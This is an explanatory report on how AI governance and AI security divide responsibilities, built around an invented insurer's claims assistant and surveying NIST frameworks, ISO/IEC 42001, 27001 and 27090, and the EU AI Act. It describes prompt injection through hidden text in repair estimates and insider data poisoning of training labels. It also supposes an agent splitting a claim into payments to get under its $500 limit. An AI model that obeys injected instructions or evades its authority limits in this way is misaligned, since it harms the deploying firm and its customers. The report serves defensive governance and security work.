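# AI governance processes and technical AI security: how the work is divided and where it must be joined

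## What AI governance and AI security each do

AI governance is the set of policies, approvals, records and oversight that an organisation uses to decide how it may build, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). AI security protects AI models, and the data, software and login credentials around them, against theft, tampering and misuse. Different people often do the two jobs. Governance staff tend to come from risk, legal and compliance departments and to work through committees and files. Security staff tend to come from IT and to use software that monitors and restricts other software.

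Scholars define governance by its aims. *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Businesses* (2020), a literature review, describes it as the rules, practices and processes that ensure a company's AI supports its strategy and objectives. A later definition, which its authors summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds the organisation's values and legal duties to the aims, and technological tools to the means. Including tools makes it less clear where governance ends, because software that records what an AI system did then counts as a governance tool, though security staff may well run it.

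*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security narrowly as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem in this sense involves a valuable asset, a weakness, and an adversary who intends to exploit it. The definition is meant to distinguish security from AI safety, the prevention of unintended harm. Governance, which is not the paper's subject, deals with both accidents and attacks.

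Suppose a home insurer wants an assistant to read incoming claims and draft decisions for a human claims handler. The insurer buys access to a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more, and adapts the model using its own past claims. A control is any specific measure that reduces a risk in this system, such as a filter that strips hidden text from uploaded documents or a rule that a manager must countersign large payments.

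A threat model is a structured account of who might attack the system, how and why. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks drawn up for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts them by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary. One line of the insurer's threat model might describe a claimant who wants an undeserved payout, can upload documents, and knows only that software reads them.

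That claimant would most obviously use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. A repair estimate might include white text on a white page telling the assistant to recommend full payment. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A dishonest roofing firm with a friend in the claims office might get its inflated invoices marked as sound in the files used to train the assistant.

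In AI governance, a lifecycle approval is a recorded decision to let a system move from one stage to the next, such as from testing to use. Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to proceed despite a risk that remains after controls are in place. A handover is the point at which governance and security staff pass each other information or a decision.

### Where the two practices came from

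Much of AI governance descends from banking. Banks have long used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and in April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on model risk, the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. People still cite that guidance as SR 11-7, but the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the new text. A bank that follows the new guidance keeps an inventory of its models, validates each important one, generally before first use, and monitors it afterwards. The bank also subjects its models to "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to force a change.

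The obligation is light because, under the OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank that departs from the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions through other software, because both are new and changing fast. So although many people treat the guidance as the model for AI governance, the agencies did not mean it to cover the insurer's assistant, even by analogy.

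The OCC addressed those systems on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the current US administration's term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, reads the framework as setting no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and the OCC does not supervise insurers. The framework is still useful as an official account of what an approval process for such systems might contain.

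AI governance also developed partly from a practice within machine learning, the model card. This is a short document that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and known limits.

AI security grew from information security, which traditionally aims to keep data confidential, intact and available, and from research on attacks against machine learning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) traces how that research changed. Early researchers crafted inputs that fooled image classifiers and studied defences against data poisoning, and they could assume that a model was a component with one narrow task, such as spotting fraud. From 2020 onwards, general-purpose language models made that assumption unreliable. An organisation may now use one model for customer service, software development and data analysis, so a single compromise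 can spread to all three. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can represent billions of dollars of research and are worth stealing in their own right.

### Five points of difference

A governance committee asks whether the insurer should use this assistant for this job, and on what terms. Under the OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may record before deployment what a system is for, what it is not for, who may invoke it, which data it may access and when a human must step in. A security engineer takes the intended purpose as given and asks how somebody could make the assistant do something else. According to Lin and colleagues, the typical security questions are whether an attacker can manipulate the system's behaviour, steal the model or poison its data.

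These questions rest on different assumptions about where harm comes from. Model risk management focuses first on the organisation's own mistakes, such as a poor assumption, bad data, or a sound model used for the wrong purpose. Security assumes an opponent who watches the defence and adapts to it. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental corruption. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

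Governance evidence, such as inventories, validation reports and signed approvals, is mostly for people who were not involved in the decisions. It lets an auditor or a court reconstruct who decided what and why, perhaps years later. Security evidence is closer to measurement. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance research, recommends that organisations log prompt injections, track the share of attacks that succeed, and have procedures for escalating incidents and applying patches. Such measurements go out of date quickly, so a clean result from March is of little use if the supplier changed the model in April.

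Governance generally moves more slowly than security. The banking agencies took fifteen years to replace their guidance, while an attacker who finds a way to get false claims paid will use it the same afternoon. The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, since designing a secure system takes months and a committee can meet at short notice. The Federal Reserve guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, provided that the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people affected about them, and puts suitable controls in place, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

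The two jobs are least interchangeable in the authority they carry. Governance staff can permit the use of an AI system. The OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, envisages people with approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates". Security staff can block and contain a system by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. A security engineer may be able to stop the claims assistant immediately but has no mandate to decide that the insurer will do without it. If the committee withdraws its approval, the assistant will keep drafting decisions until somebody with the right access turns it off.

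### The claims assistant from proposal to retirement

The table covers each stage in the life of the insurer's assistant. The insurer is invented, and a real one would divide the tasks differently, but at each stage either governance or security has something the other needs before it can do its part properly.

| Stage | Governance act | Security act | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The claims director states the purpose, and a committee classifies the risk | An engineer writes the threat model | The threat model reaches the committee before it approves the project |
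| Data collection | Lawyers check that the insurer may train on past claims and record where each file came from | Engineers restrict who can edit the files and look for signs of data poisoning | Security receives the record of sources and returns a list of suspect files |
| Building or purchase | The committee approves the supplier and the contract terms | Engineers examine the supplier's access, updates and software components | The committee receives the findings, with a list of what the supplier would not disclose |
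| Testing | Independent validators compare the assistant's drafts with experienced handlers' decisions | Testers attack it, for instance with hidden instructions in repair estimates | Validators receive the attack results and the weaknesses still open |
| Release | A named executive signs the lifecycle approval and any risk acceptance | Engineers set permissions, switch on logging and rehearse a shutdown | Security receives the signed limits and turns them into permissions |
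| Operation | The committee reviews errors and complaints, and reassesses after material changes | Analysts watch for attacks and contain incidents | An incident record reopens the approval |
| Retirement | The committee ends the approval and decides which records to keep | Engineers revoke credentials and delete the adapted model and surplus data | Proof of deletion lets the committee close the inventory entry |

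At the proposal stage, the committee could classify the risk by its consequences rather than by how advanced the model is. OCC (2026) advises examiners that a bank may do this, since a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Suppose that after a year the insurer lets its assistant pay claims below $500 without a handler. Hardly any code changes, but a successful prompt injection, which used to produce a bad draft that a handler might catch, now results in a payment. The approval and the threat model are both out of date, so whoever made the change needs to tell both the governance and security teams.

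Buying the model makes both governance and security harder. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, and asks a bank to apply the same principles anyway, partly by comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. That comparison can reveal an ordinary error, which shows up as a run of bad decisions, but a deliberately planted flaw may not show up until the attacker uses it. If the insurer's engineers can't inspect the supplier's training data, they have to rely on the supplier's assurances and limit what the assistant can reach in case those assurances are wrong.

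Governance and security tests can give very different results for the same system. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites published results for an early version of GPT-4 that had email addresses placed in its context. The model disclosed none of them when testers simply asked, 51% after testers showed it one example of disclosure, and 84% after three.

The release decision depends on which weaknesses remain after testing. Suppose testers hid instructions in 200 repair estimates, and six of them still influenced the draft. An executive might reasonably accept that risk because a handler reads every draft before the insurer pays. But if handlers under pressure begin approving drafts in four seconds each, the insurer is running a risk that nobody accepted, and the evidence is in the security team's logs, where no governance officer will think to look.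 A well-written risk acceptance names the condition it depends on and the person who will report when that condition fails.

Many organisations lack even the first of these handovers. Gekker and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook for 2025, in which only 37% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. Some of the others presumably approved AI tools without such a process.

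### Whether security is part of governance

Writers disagree about whether governance includes security or security includes governance. Jiang and colleagues place security within governance and divide governance into three kinds of security. "Intrinsic security" concerns the model's own reliability, including its resistance to attack. "Derivative security" covers privacy, bias and misuse, and "ethical security" covers law and accountability. They justify the last label by arguing that failures to protect rights or assign responsibility can undermine the security of institutions. This is a very broad use of the word, and a security engineer at the insurer would not recognise most of it as part of the job.

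Gekker and colleagues instead describe AI security broadly, as a field that spans strategy, policy, institutions, engineering and governance. One of the four themes of their agenda is governing AI agents. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, even begin their definition of AI security with accountability, which most governance officers would consider their own responsibility. Cisco sells security products, so it may have a commercial interest in a broad definition.

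Other sources list governance and security side by side. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an audit firm, include "Governance" and "Security and Misuse" as two of ten categories. The OCC framework also has one component for governance and accountability and another for cybersecurity, though both are in one document on how a bank should manage AI.

Whether AI security is part of AI governance is partly a matter of definition. Security is included if governance means everything by which an organisation directs itself, but it is a separate activity with different skills if governance means the people and procedures that grant approvals. The substantive issue is whether the people who approve a system may overrule the people who defend it. Putting security under governance means that somebody must weigh a known weakness against the benefits of launching and sign for the result, but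 the weakness may become one line in a business case written by people who want to launch. Separate programmes protect the independence needed for effective challenge, but staff in each may assume that the other is handling a problem.

That last worry has some support in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), which compares the main governance frameworks with the main catalogues of attacks. The frameworks set out what an organisation must achieve, and the catalogues classify threats to a system, but neither settles who on an engineering team owns an incident or when to roll a system back. An insurer could adopt one of each and still have nobody to call when its assistant fails overnight. Separate staffs with a shared, signed risk acceptance look like the better arrangement, provided that the organisation also records whom to call and how to reach them. This leaves open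 which executive should be accountable for the whole.

### The careless employee and the autonomous agent

A common rule of thumb, which works in easy cases, makes governance responsible for harm the organization causes and security responsible for harm others cause. If the assistant undervalues claims from older houses because the training data contained too few of them, the insurer made the error and its validators should have caught it. If a stranger steals the adapted model, security has failed.

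A claims handler who is behind on the week's work might paste a customer's medical report into a free chatbot that the insurer never approved. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders as adversaries, but this handler has no malice, so the event falls outside their definition of security. Under the rule of thumb, too, the case belongs to governance. Yet the governance office has only a policy against such tools, and the policy did not prevent the paste. Security staff install and run the controls that might have prevented it, such as software that blocks confidential files from leaving the network. They are also the people who can find out what left, and whether the handler's colleagues do the same thing every day. Governance still has work to do, because the handler may have turned to the chatbot after repeated committee reviews delayed the approved assistant.

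A careless mistake can also lead to an attack. For example, a handler might leave the assistant's password in a shared document, and a thief might find it a week later. The rule would assign the incident to one department before the thief finds the password and to another afterward, although the remedy is to change the password in both cases.

Autonomous agents are harder still to classify. Suppose the assistant that pays small claims on its own splits a $1,400 claim into three payments to stay under its $500 limit. No outsider told it to, and the insurer's own system did the damage, so under the rule the case belongs to governance. Lin and colleagues would likewise put misaligned objectives under safety. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, include the containment of potentially malicious AI agents in their definition of security. The experts they consulted ranked permission frameworks for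 agents third in importance among the field's priorities, and threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure fifth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are the judgement of a small group, 14 of whom attended the scoring workshop, and several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. But the case for treating containment as security doesn't depend on the rankings, because an agent with credentials and the ability to plan can do what an intruder with the same credentials can do, and the same defences limit both.

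*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control that the insurer needs here. Access control determines which data a system may reach, while action control determines, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. A limit of $500 per payment is poor action control because it ignores the payments before and after, whereas a limit per claim would have stopped the split.

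Setting limits on an agent's authority is a governance decision and enforcing them is a security task, so every extension of that authority requires both. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar position using a theoretical economic model. In the model, AI capability can grow faster than the controls that contain it, and a firm may then gain more from reducing the damage of a breach than from buying a more capable system. The paper suggests policies that tie wider permission to deploy to conditions such as limiting access to what the task requires, containing incidents, and logging the authority each system holds.

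The rule of thumb is also hard to apply in practice, because people have to know the cause of an incident before they have investigated it. When three odd payments appear in the insurer's accounts, they may come from the agent's own reasoning or from an instruction hidden in the claimant's paperwork, and for the first hour nobody will know which. In either case, security staff should suspend the agent's power to pay, keep the logs, and send the incident record to the committee. If the cause proves to be a hidden instruction, the engineers need to fix the vulnerability. If the agent made the payments without such an instruction, the committee has to decide whether it should ever have had the power to pay.

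## Paired standards from NIST and ISO

Two standards bodies, NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), have each written one document about governing AI and another about security. NIST, the US agency that published the attack taxonomy, provides its documents for free, and they are voluntary for private companies. ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, writes its computing standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission, under the label ISO/IEC, and sells them. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets certain ISO standards, but NIST runs no certification scheme for its frameworks, so a customer who wants documented proof from a supplier is more likely to ask for an ISO certificate.

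### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the governance half of the American pair. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST describes it as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use. The framework lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and staff training. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and which parts come from other companies. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks, including whether it goes ahead with the system.

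The home insurer's committee could use the framework roughly as follows. In mapping, it would establish that the claims assistant affects people who never chose to deal with it, and that the underlying language model belongs to a supplier. In measuring, it would check how often the assistant's drafts differ from experienced handlers' decisions, and whether they differ more for older houses. In managing, an executive would decide whether to release, limit or drop the assistant, and a named person would be responsible for switching it off if it goes wrong.

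NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. A resilient system keeps working, or fails safely, when something unexpected happens. A secure one also keeps out people who have no right to use or change it. NIST gives data poisoning and model theft as examples of security problems. One of the 72 outcomes, under Measure, is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience.

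The framework contains little on how to do that evaluation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) points out that the framework refers readers to NIST's security publications for methods. The insurer's committee could therefore meet the outcome by filing a report from its engineers that no committee member can judge.

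Still, it makes sense to list security beside six other characteristics because, as NIST acknowledges, they can conflict, and a committee has to settle the conflict. For example, an engineer investigating hidden instructions in repair estimates would like to keep every document the assistant has read, but a privacy officer would like to delete the customers' medical details in some of them within weeks. Somebody with authority over both people has to choose a retention period.

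NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those subjects relates to the security outcome.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's general guide to security is the Cybersecurity Framework. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, has 106 outcomes under six functions. Govern covers strategy, roles and suppliers. Identify covers what the organisation owns and what threatens it. Protect covers safeguards, Detect covers finding attacks, and Respond and Recover cover what the organisation does after finding one. Govern was new in version 2.0, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also has a function of that name, so an organisation using both frameworks will write down roles and policies under each.

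A community profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to one setting and ranks the framework's outcomes by their importance there. NIST has made such profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) does the same for AI in three "focus areas". Secure covers attacks on an organisation's own AI systems, such as the claims assistant. Defend covers using AI for security, for instance to search the insurer's login records for intruders. Thwart covers attackers who use AI, perhaps to imitate the finance director's voice on the phone.

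Defend complicates the usual division of labour because a security team that buys an AI tool to hunt for intruders becomes the owner of an AI system, which the governance committee ought to examine like any other. According to the law firm Covington, the draft's suggestions include adding AI agents to security teams and deciding in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy during an incident. The insurer's security engineers could reasonably object to a three-month committee review when attackers are already using similar tools. But an agent that can lock accounts might lock the wrong ones, and the people who bought it are poorly placed to review it independently.

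For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, the draft lists considerations for the three areas and proposes a priority of high, moderate or foundational. Covington gives examples from each function. Under Govern, an organisation would add AI-specific risks to its formal statement of how much risk it will tolerate. Under Identify, it would include AI models, agents, data and access keys in its inventory. Under Protect, it would give each AI system its own identity and credentials, so that an engineer can revoke the assistant's access without affecting anyone else's. Under Detect, it would work out what new monitoring it needs to follow an AI system's actions, and under Respond, it would set criteria for sorting AI incidents.

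The draft's longest table, at about 20 pages, covers Govern. Detect and Respond get about eight pages each, and Recover about six. Page counts are a crude measure, but a document for security staff with this much on strategy, roles and suppliers will overlap heavily with the governance office's existing work.

### Where the profile stands

NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, held a workshop on 14 January 2026 and closed the comment period on 30 January. By then, more than 6,500 people had joined the group that NIST consults on the profile. The agency received over 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, according to its slides, *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*. More than half made technical points about individual outcomes. Some commenters asked NIST to explain the draft's phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." Their request seems fair, since a reader of a guide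 to AI security presumably wants to know whether AI changes anything for a given outcome and, if not, why not.

NIST held three further working sessions in April and May 2026. In August it published a report on the January workshop, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which lists governance among the main themes. NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026, but the project's current web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no such draft. NIST's roadmap has the public draft, another workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version, so an organisation that adopts the profile today is adopting a consultation document.

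The new name comes from a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST has not changed its older publications, so compliance officers must now search for its guidance under both names.

Participants in the profile's early development raised its overlap with the AI Risk Management Framework. According to slides from the April 2025 workshop (NIST, 2025), they wanted to extend existing frameworks instead of reinventing them, and were interested in mapping concepts between the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI framework and NIST's Privacy Framework. Some went further and called for integrating the AI framework. NIST has chosen mapping, and promises in its release on the draft that the finished profile will contain mappings to other NIST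 resources, including the AI framework.

A mapping pairs each outcome in one document with its nearest equivalents in another. With one, the insurer could use the engineers' attack report to satisfy both the security profile and the AI framework's outcome on security and resilience. Integration would have been more ambitious, because NIST would have had to decide which set of roles takes precedence when both apply.

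By January 2026 the discussion had moved on from overlap with the AI framework, which is not among the ten themes in NIST's summary of that month's workshop. Participants described multidisciplinary governance bodies and new posts such as chief AI officer, and NIST reports that questions remain about who is accountable for the security of AI. People at working sessions in the summer of 2025 had already made a similar complaint, about the tension between adopting AI quickly and "unclear ownership for managing AI risk". These are NIST's own summaries of what people told it, and people who attend such workshops probably care more about security than most. Even so, practitioners who had a 100-page draft to consult were still unsure who was responsible.

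### Control overlays for AI

An engineer given an outcome such as "the organisation protects stored data" must still choose how to achieve it. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists more than 1,000 security and privacy controls for this purpose, and federal agencies must use the catalogue for most of their systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls, adapted to one kind of system.

NIST is planning overlays for five uses of AI: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project page, describes them as focused on implementation, down to components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. The insurer's assistant would begin under the overlay for generative assistants. Once it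 paid small claims on its own, it would need the single-agent overlay too, which gives the committee a convenient sign that its old approval no longer fits.

Progress has been slow. In August 2025, NIST issued a concept paper and said it aimed to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026. NIST's project page, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), updated on 20 October, lists only the concept paper and an annotated outline from January. NIST decided to address the uses one at a time, and the outline covers predictive AI, meaning models that score or forecast, such as one that estimates the chance of fraud. Engineers protecting language models do not yet have an overlay to work from.

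### ISO's two management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 27001, now in its 2022 edition, is the older and much better-known standard for managing information security. Each describes a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, reviews and audits an organisation uses to run its controls.

The two standards share a structure that ISO uses for all its management-system standards. Clauses 4 to 10 cover, in order, the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Under either standard, the insurer's top management must adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess risks, keep records, run internal audits and correct the problems they find. An insurer that already holds the security certificate can reuse its audit calendar, document system and annual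 management review when it applies for the other.

The differences are mostly in Annex A, each standard's list of reference controls. ISO/IEC 27001 has 93: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. The technological ones include restricting access, keeping backups, logging and watching for unusual activity. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 in nine areas: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most of these controls produce a document or a decision. A security engineer would recognise the one on event logs and perhaps a handful of others.

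Neither annex is compulsory as a whole. An organisation first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs, then checks them against Annex A for anything it has overlooked. Its statement of applicability lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others. If the insurer sells no AI, it can explain that and omit the control on AI customers. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore run quite different controls, so a customer who wants to know which controls a company has chosen needs to see its statement.

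ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not. The organisation must consider how a system could affect individuals, groups and society, both when it works as intended and when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 concerns the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It would probably miss the assistant's low valuations of claims on older houses, because no information has leaked, nobody has tampered with anything and the system is running normally. The impact assessment should catch them, because some customers are getting less than they are owed.

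Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, normally for three years with an annual audit. A certificate under either standard covers a management system within a stated scope, such as one division or one set of services. The insurer's security certificate might cover its data centre and customer database but leave out the claims assistant, which the supplier hosts. Its AI certificate might cover the insurer as a user of AI but not the supplier that trained the model. Neither certificate means that anyone has tested the assistant against an attacker, and nor does SOC 2, the auditors' report that many American software customers request.

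### ISO's guidance on attacks against AI

ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is ISO's first standard devoted to attacks on AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, so auditors can't certify anyone against it.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by a security consultancy, counts at least a dozen types of attack in the standard, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. The standard spends about a page on each, describing the attack, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex matches attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they threaten. The advice on detection and mitigation draws partly on ISO/IEC 42001, so ISO/IEC 27090 comes closest of ISO's documents to connecting its governance and security standards.

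IsecT is concerned that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely omits accidents and insider threats. The committee also began work four years ago, in 2022, which is a long time in this field. NIST moves faster, partly because it doesn't need national bodies to agree. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft by Maia Hamin that updates the 2025 attack taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues and focuses on attacks against AI agents. Comments are open until 18 December. NIST intends the draft for people who govern AI systems as well as those who build them, and hopes it will provide a common language for later standards.

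### One poisoned dataset under four documents

The dishonest roofing firm with a friend in the claims office is a useful test of how the standards fit together. Suppose the insurer trains its assistant on 40,000 past claims, each labelled to show whether a handler found the invoice sound. The friend, whose job includes correcting mislabelled files, marks all 150 of the roofing firm's invoices in the training data as sound. The assistant learns to recommend payment whenever an invoice carries the firm's letterhead.

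Ordinary testing may well miss this. Validators typically set aside some past claims, run the assistant on them and compare its answers with the labels. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about four of the altered files. On those four, the assistant's answers would match the labels because both are wrong in the same way, so the insurer would count them as correct.

The table shows what each of the four documents contributes. The Cyber AI Profile takes its outcomes from the Cybersecurity Framework, so its row covers both.

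| Document | Owner | Assessment | Technical measure | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Documented roles, with executives responsible for decisions about AI risk | Evaluation of security and resilience | None in detail; refers readers to security guidance | Monitoring of the system in use |
| Cyber AI Profile (voluntary, draft) | Roles and authorities for security risk | Assessment of security risks, including AI-specific attacks | Protection of stored data; tested backups of critical AI assets | A whole function, Detect |
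| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI roles; designated managers accept the remaining risk | Required, for both risk and impact | Records of data's origin and checks on its quality, if selected | Monitoring and event logs, if selected |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A named owner for each security risk | Required, for security risk | Access limits, backups and logging, if selected | Monitoring for unusual behaviour, if selected |

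ISO/IEC 27001 has the strictest rule on ownership. The insurer must identify an owner for each security risk, and that person must approve the plan for treating it and accept any remaining risk. A control in Annex A also calls for an inventory of information and its owners. Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers approve the plan for AI risks. The insurer could comply with both standards by making the claims director responsible for the past claims and the head of data science responsible for the assistant. Poisoned data would then concern both of them, but neither standard requires them to discuss it.

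Both ISO standards also require a risk assessment, but its quality depends on which threats the people doing it think of. ISO/IEC 27001 has no list of attacks on AI, so a team with no machine-learning experience might consider that past claims could be stolen but never that they could be altered. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 does mention data poisoning as a threat to consider. The impact assessment should also show that honest policyholders pay for inflated invoices through their premiums.

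The technical measures and the detection controls are in the annexes, so they are marked "if selected" in the table. An insurer seeking a certificate must have a risk owner and a risk assessment, but it may leave out a particular safeguard if it can justify doing so. In practice, an auditor would be surprised if it left out access limits or monitoring. But these controls are better suited to catching someone without authorized access. The friend has permission to edit the labels, works normal hours and uses her own password, so the log would record 150 corrections and nothing would trigger an alarm in the security software.

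A simple check would work, which is to group the past claims by repair firm and compare how often handlers questioned the invoices. If they query one invoice in five from other roofers, they should have queried about 30 of this firm's 150, so a count of zero should be investigated. Data scientists could run the comparison under the data-quality control in ISO/IEC 42001. But a data scientist who found an odd pattern would probably look for a mistake and correct the labels, whereas a security analyst would want to know who had edited them and what else that person had accessed or changed. None of the four documents gives anyone the job of reporting the pattern to the security team.

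ISO/IEC 27090 gives specific advice on poisoning, and a careful insurer would read it before training a model. But if IsecT is right that the standard largely leaves out insider threats, it will be weakest on poisoning by an insider.

It is also unclear who should decide what to do with the assistant itself. Once the insurer discovers the fraud, its security staff can restore the original labels if they have a backup from before the friend's edits, but that doesn't change the model, which has already learned from the false labels. Someone must decide whether to suspend the assistant, retrain it or let it run with an extra check on roofing claims, and someone must review the payments already made. The AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to assigning that decision, with an outcome that makes specific people responsible for deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its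 intended use. But on the evidence available that morning, the assistant's results still look fine, and the insurer knows only that the training data was bad.

The insurer can fill these gaps within the existing standards. It could name one person as owner of the training data in both management systems, and require anyone who finds an unexplained pattern in that data to report it to security before correcting it. It could also write into the assistant's approval that confirmed tampering with the training data suspends the approval until the committee meets.

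### Whether the documents duplicate each other

The complaint about duplication has a lot of truth in it. An insurer that wants both ISO certificates has to consider 131 controls in two annexes and produce two statements of applicability. Both annexes have controls on policies, roles, suppliers and logs. Both NIST frameworks have a Govern function, and the finished profile will add AI-specific considerations to one of them. According to NIST's slides, chief information security officers, who run security programmes, are already fully occupied with daily operations and would benefit from help with priorities. A small company may have one person for all of this, who will be tempted to copy paragraphs from one file into the other.

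Much of the duplication is easy to remove, however, at least on the ISO side. The common clause structure exists so that an organisation can run several management systems as one. The insurer can have a single policy on document control, one internal audit team and one management review that covers both security and AI. Certification bodies offer combined audits. NIST's mappings, when they arrive, should similarly reduce duplicated evidence. NIST is also drafting a handbook for executives, SP 800-100 Revision 1, which explains how its main frameworks relate to one another and was open for comment until 4 December (NIST, 2026). Such a guide is sensible given how many frameworks NIST has published.

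Merging the assessments would be a mistake. The older-house problem and the poisoned-label problem both lead the assistant to make bad recommendations, but the insurer finds them by different methods and needs different people to fix them. A combined assessment treated as security work would tend to leave out the first problem, because there is no attacker, while one treated as AI governance might reduce the second to a line about data quality.

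According to NIST's slides, AI practitioners and security practitioners also have little training in common, play different roles in managing risk and use different terms. People cite these differences both for and against a single document that would bring the two groups together. Such a document would probably contain a chapter for each group, and each group would read only its own. A shared vocabulary is a more modest aim, and both the profile and the new attack taxonomy are attempts at one.

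Separate documents also let NIST reissue its list of attacks every year or so without changing the framework for assigning responsibility. Participants in the January workshop asked NIST to keep very specific guidance out of the profile because it would soon go out of date. That is reasonable for a document about outcomes, but engineers still need the specifics. They will have them only if the more detailed documents are published, and the first overlay is already late.

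The insurer would do best to run one management system with two assessments inside it. It would then hold one set of meetings and keep one risk register, with separate columns for harm to the company's information and harm to other people. The poisoned claims would have a single row in the register, with entries in both columns and one named owner.

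## How the EU AI Act joins approval and cybersecurity

Private companies can choose whether to follow the NIST and ISO documents, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is law. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly produced. For each high-risk system, the Act makes one company responsible for both the approval records and the defences, and requires it to document them together.

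A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment and law enforcement. The home insurer's claims assistant is probably outside the list, which covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

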